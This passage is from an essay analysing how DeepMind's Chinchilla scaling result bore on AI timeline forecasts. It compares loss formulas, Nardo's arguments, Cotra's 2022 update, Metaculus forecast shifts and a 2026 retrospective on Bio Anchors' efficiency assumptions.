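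The formulas themselves give a better idea of how much was at stake. OpenAI's combined formula, as Nardo writes it, is

L = (1.54 × 10^10 / N^0.738 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D)^0.103.

With unlimited parameters, the first term vanishes, so the loss varies only with the amount of text. The next table shows how much such a model's loss would fall with ten times as much text.

| Increase in text | OpenAI's formula | DeepMind's formula | Epoch AI's constants |
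|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion to 23 billion tokens | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 300 billion to 3 trillion tokens | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 trillion to 30 trillion tokens | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The formulas nearly agree in the first row, which lies within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. At the amounts of text that developers have used since 2022, OpenAI's formula predicts three to eight times as much improvement as DeepMind's. So nostalgebraist was right that DeepMind's formula implied slower returns, but almost all of the difference comes from extrapolating beyond the tested range.

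In Nardo's broader comparison of the two formulas, DeepMind's predicted worse performance for very large models, whether developers followed the Kaplan rule, the Chinchilla rule or their actual trend up to 2022.

Nardo declined to conclude that advanced AI would come later, because OpenAI's formula has no term for irreducible loss and so must fail at some scale. It predicts a loss of 1.69 for Chinchilla, which DeepMind's formula predicts only for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that OpenAI's formula was already predicting losses that were too low at Chinchilla's scale.

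The answer also depends on whether a forecaster cares about the total loss or only the avoidable part. Ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable loss by DeepMind's formula, or 34 per cent with Epoch AI's constants, and about a tenth of the total loss by OpenAI's formula. Someone who thinks ability depends on how close a model gets to the best possible prediction would find nothing discouraging in DeepMind's formula. The argument for a later date works best against a forecaster who had picked a target loss and extended OpenAI's curve to reach it, which neither Cotra nor most people in the discussion had done.

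### Room to learn from less text

Nardo's other argument for an earlier date compares language models with people. If DeepMind was right, models were limited mainly by a lack of text, and people learn well from much less. Llama 3.1's training set is over 4,000 times as large as Nardo's upper estimate of the text a person could take in during 50 years. Better methods therefore had more room to help than forecasters had realised. The comparison would have given no such reason for optimism if OpenAI had been right that models mainly lacked parameters, because the brain has far more of them than any model did.

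Felix Hofstätter, commenting on the essay, thought this could just as well mean that advanced AI would come later, because progress through data efficiency needs new ideas, which may not come. Progress through larger models needs only more compute, which people can forecast reasonably well.

Nardo answered with an analogy. A friend running a marathon reaches halfway in an hour and a half, so you expect her to finish in about four hours. Then you learn that her shoelaces have been untied the whole time. You should now expect her to finish sooner, because she ran that fast with a handicap and will probably notice and tie the laces. If you hadn't known her halfway time, the same news would have made you expect a slower race. Language models had likewise become impressive despite learning badly from text, so the discovery of this flaw was a reason to expect more from them.

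Paradiddle, another commenter, objected that everybody knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody knew how to make a model learn as much from a page as a person does, and research programmes can stall for a long time for lack of an idea. Matt Goldenberg pointed out that discovering a large improvement shows that large improvements exist, but also leaves one fewer to find. Which of these matters more depends on how many large improvements you thought there were to begin with.

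The analogy treats two handicaps as one. Developers had split their compute badly, which was like an untied shoelace because they could fix it in their next training run. But Nardo had already counted that improvement as an immediate gain. Inefficient use of data is more like a poor running style, which the runner may or may not be able to change before the finish. Paradiddle's is therefore a strong objection to the argument about data efficiency, while Goldenberg gives a strong reason not to expect another gain like Chinchilla's.

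Measurements of past progress don't settle whether data efficiency is easy to improve. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI found that new methods had helped more where compute was the bottleneck than where data was. Ho and colleagues estimated the opposite for language models. Comparing a 2012 network with GPT-3, they attributed about 17 per cent of the improvement to better use of data and 2 per cent to better use of parameters. But they could not reliably separate the two effects with their data, and neither rate of improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero by itself.

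In small experiments in 2025, Kim and colleagues reached the same loss with about a fifth of the text. That is real progress, but far short of a factor of 4,000. Hofstätter's worry seems to me the best guide to how the argument should affect a forecast. The argument should widen the range of dates more than it moves the middle.

Nardo was somewhat more confident of a related argument, that models learn real regularities in language and don't just store their training text. A model that only memorised would need twice the parameters for twice the text, while one that finds patterns needs fewer parameters per token, and the Chinchilla rule calls for far fewer per token than developers had been using. Nardo concluded that people who had dismissed language models as lookup tables should take them more seriously as a route to advanced AI. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter supports the argument,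 because at Chinchilla's loss 20 tokens hold about 56 bits of information that the model can't predict, more than a 16-bit parameter can store. The growth rates don't support it, since equal growth in parameters and text is what Nardo expected of a lookup table.

### Cotra's 2022 probabilities

In August 2022, two years after she had finished most of the work on Bio Anchors, Cotra published new probabilities for transformative AI. Her new median date was ten years earlier than her previous one.

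| Probability that transformative AI has arrived | Date in 2020 | Date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Her probability for 2036 rose from 15 to 35 per cent. She counted the Chinchilla result as a reason for a later date but did not put a number on its effect. She judged her reasons for a later date much weaker than those for an earlier one.

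She moved her date earlier mainly because she came to think a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would only need to automate most of AI research, since the resulting systems could speed up the rest. Such a model might also not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so developers could train it on short tasks with much less compute. She also gave more weight to simply scaling up language models, and expected growing profits to attract more investment in research.

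The last item on her list was a correction to the price of computing. She had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Hilton's estimate of the Chinchilla correction was about the same size in the opposite direction, so one of her least important reasons for an earlier date was enough to cancel it. Chinchilla's true effect on her forecast was probably even smaller, because her original range of assumptions about data had included the Chinchilla rule.

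Chinchilla's scaling rule made Cotra's calculation come out later, but the model's benchmark score was probably also a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. Cotra cited benchmark scores that had risen faster than forecasters predicted. A commenter noted that most of the surprise came from two benchmarks, one of them MMLU, where Chinchilla had passed the forecasters' figure for June 2023 more than a year early.

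Effects this small were hard to see among Cotra's other uncertainties. One reader worked out that her new numbers implied a yearly chance of advanced AI arriving of nearly 4 per cent in the late 2030s, then a sudden drop to 1 per cent in the 2040s. Cotra defended some decline on the grounds that companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly, but she had warned that the numbers were rough and likely to change.

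### Metaculus in the spring of 2022

Forecasts also moved on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Its users were predicting when a "weakly general" AI would appear, meaning a single system that can pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a university entrance exam and play a video game. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the combined forecast had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then fell to 2033 in one week of April.

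Chinchilla was not the only possible cause of the fall, which came about two weeks after DeepMind's paper. *Mantic Monday* lists it as one of three milestones, alongside PaLM and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2. The post that best captured the mood on LessWrong left Chinchilla out. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) quotes the post's anonymous writer, who saw a better than 30 per cent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in only three to seven years. The writer based this on four releases from the previous week, including PaLM and DALL-E 2.

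The pessimistic mood may itself have moved the forecast. Early that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had announced that he now expected humanity to fail. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, and a post on Astral Codex Ten raised the question of whether they were reacting to evidence or to each other. The pool of forecasters had also changed. The number who had answered the question rose from 284 to 354 in a month, and newcomers drawn by alarming news may already have expected earlier dates.

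The forecast had already stood at about 2032 in August 2020 before climbing to 2047 by October 2021, so part of the 2022 fall to 2033 only reversed an earlier rise. Commenters on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a LessWrong post, disagreed about when the fall began. One placed the turning point in December 2021, too early for Chinchilla, PaLM or DALL-E 2 to explain it. Another fitted a line to the forecasts from 2022 and found that, if the trend continued, the predicted date would match the current date on 31 October 2023.

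The forecast date kept moving earlier after people had time to absorb DeepMind's paper. Metaculus had a separate question about its own future forecasts, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first artificial general intelligence* (2020). When it closed on 26 April, four weeks after the paper, the median answer was May 2035. The date top forecasters actually expected on 1 July was June 2030. Some of the 81 people who answered had probably not revised old predictions, but the gap suggests that much of the movement came after the question closed.

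DeepMind's Gato, a single system released in May that could hold a conversation and play video games, probably caused some of it. One forecaster, who had doubted that anybody would bother to combine those abilities, moved from 2034 to 2026 after seeing it. That change was a reaction to the wording of the question and had nothing to do with how much text a model needs. By 9 December, New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded a date of October 2027.

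So there is no good way to isolate Chinchilla's effect on the Metaculus forecasts. Given the timing, it could have contributed to the April drop, but PaLM and DALL-E 2 were more visible demonstrations and came out closer to the drop.

### Where Bio Anchors went wrong

In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited Bio Anchors to find out why its date now looked about twenty years too late. He relied on a report card by John Crox, which compares the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates. The table gives the main figures, with the 2020 growth in compute calculated from the other two.

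| Growth per year | Assumed in Bio Anchors | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 were slower, and come to about 2.5-fold.) Alexander mainly blamed the second row, which does account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, counted in doublings. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of chips. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the date moved from a median of 2043 to 2030.

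Cotra's figure for efficiency came mostly from a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can optimize directly for a benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model. She said at the time that she had spent less effort on this estimate than on any other main part of her forecast.

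AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then, and the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88 per cent halves every three weeks. Alexander concluded that progress at the frontier is faster because the problems there are harder. The three-week rate can't last, since it would mean an efficiency gain of about 250,000-fold in a year, but even the slowest estimate in the study is more than three times as fast as Cotra's.

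*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests another explanation, that the largest gains from new methods appear only at large scale. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, it estimates that a decade of new methods may have brought only a 20-fold saving, less than the improvement in hardware. A study of small models could then have been accurate and still misled anyone forecasting large ones. This explanation would also mean that progress in methods will slow if companies stop increasing their compute.

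Chinchilla accounted for a modest part of what Cotra missed. Over six years, the difference between growth of 1.3-fold and 3.0-fold a year compounds to about 150-fold, or a little over seven doublings. DeepMind's rule accounted for between one and two of those doublings. Faster growth also shrinks the effect of the correction toward a later date. A tenfold increase in the compute needed for a brain-sized model would delay the date by about two and a half years at Cotra's rates, but by only one year at Epoch AI's.

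Some people had questioned Cotra's efficiency forecast early. In a critique of Bio Anchors, nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model and based its efficiency forecast on a single paper about images. A reader of her 2022 update asked whether she still assumed efficiency would double every two and a half years, having heard that newer data suggested one year. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that none of her changes that year had simply raised this rate. The rate turned out to matter much more than the one- or two-year change to her date that readers debated making because of Chinchilla.

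### Dates in 2026

Most forecasts have changed a lot since 2022. Alexander described serious opinion in 2026 as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra later gave a milestone weaker than transformative AI a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had put the chances of transformative AI by those same years at only about 5 and 10 per cent.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a different method from Bio Anchors. The group estimates when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model estimated the compute needed to reach that point from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The update moved the dates only slightly closer, but the group was somewhat more confident in them because its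 model and evidence had improved.

A forecast of this kind starts from what existing systems can do, so it doesn't need to assume a particular model size. More efficient training then counts as extra compute, which can only make the predicted date for advanced AI earlier.
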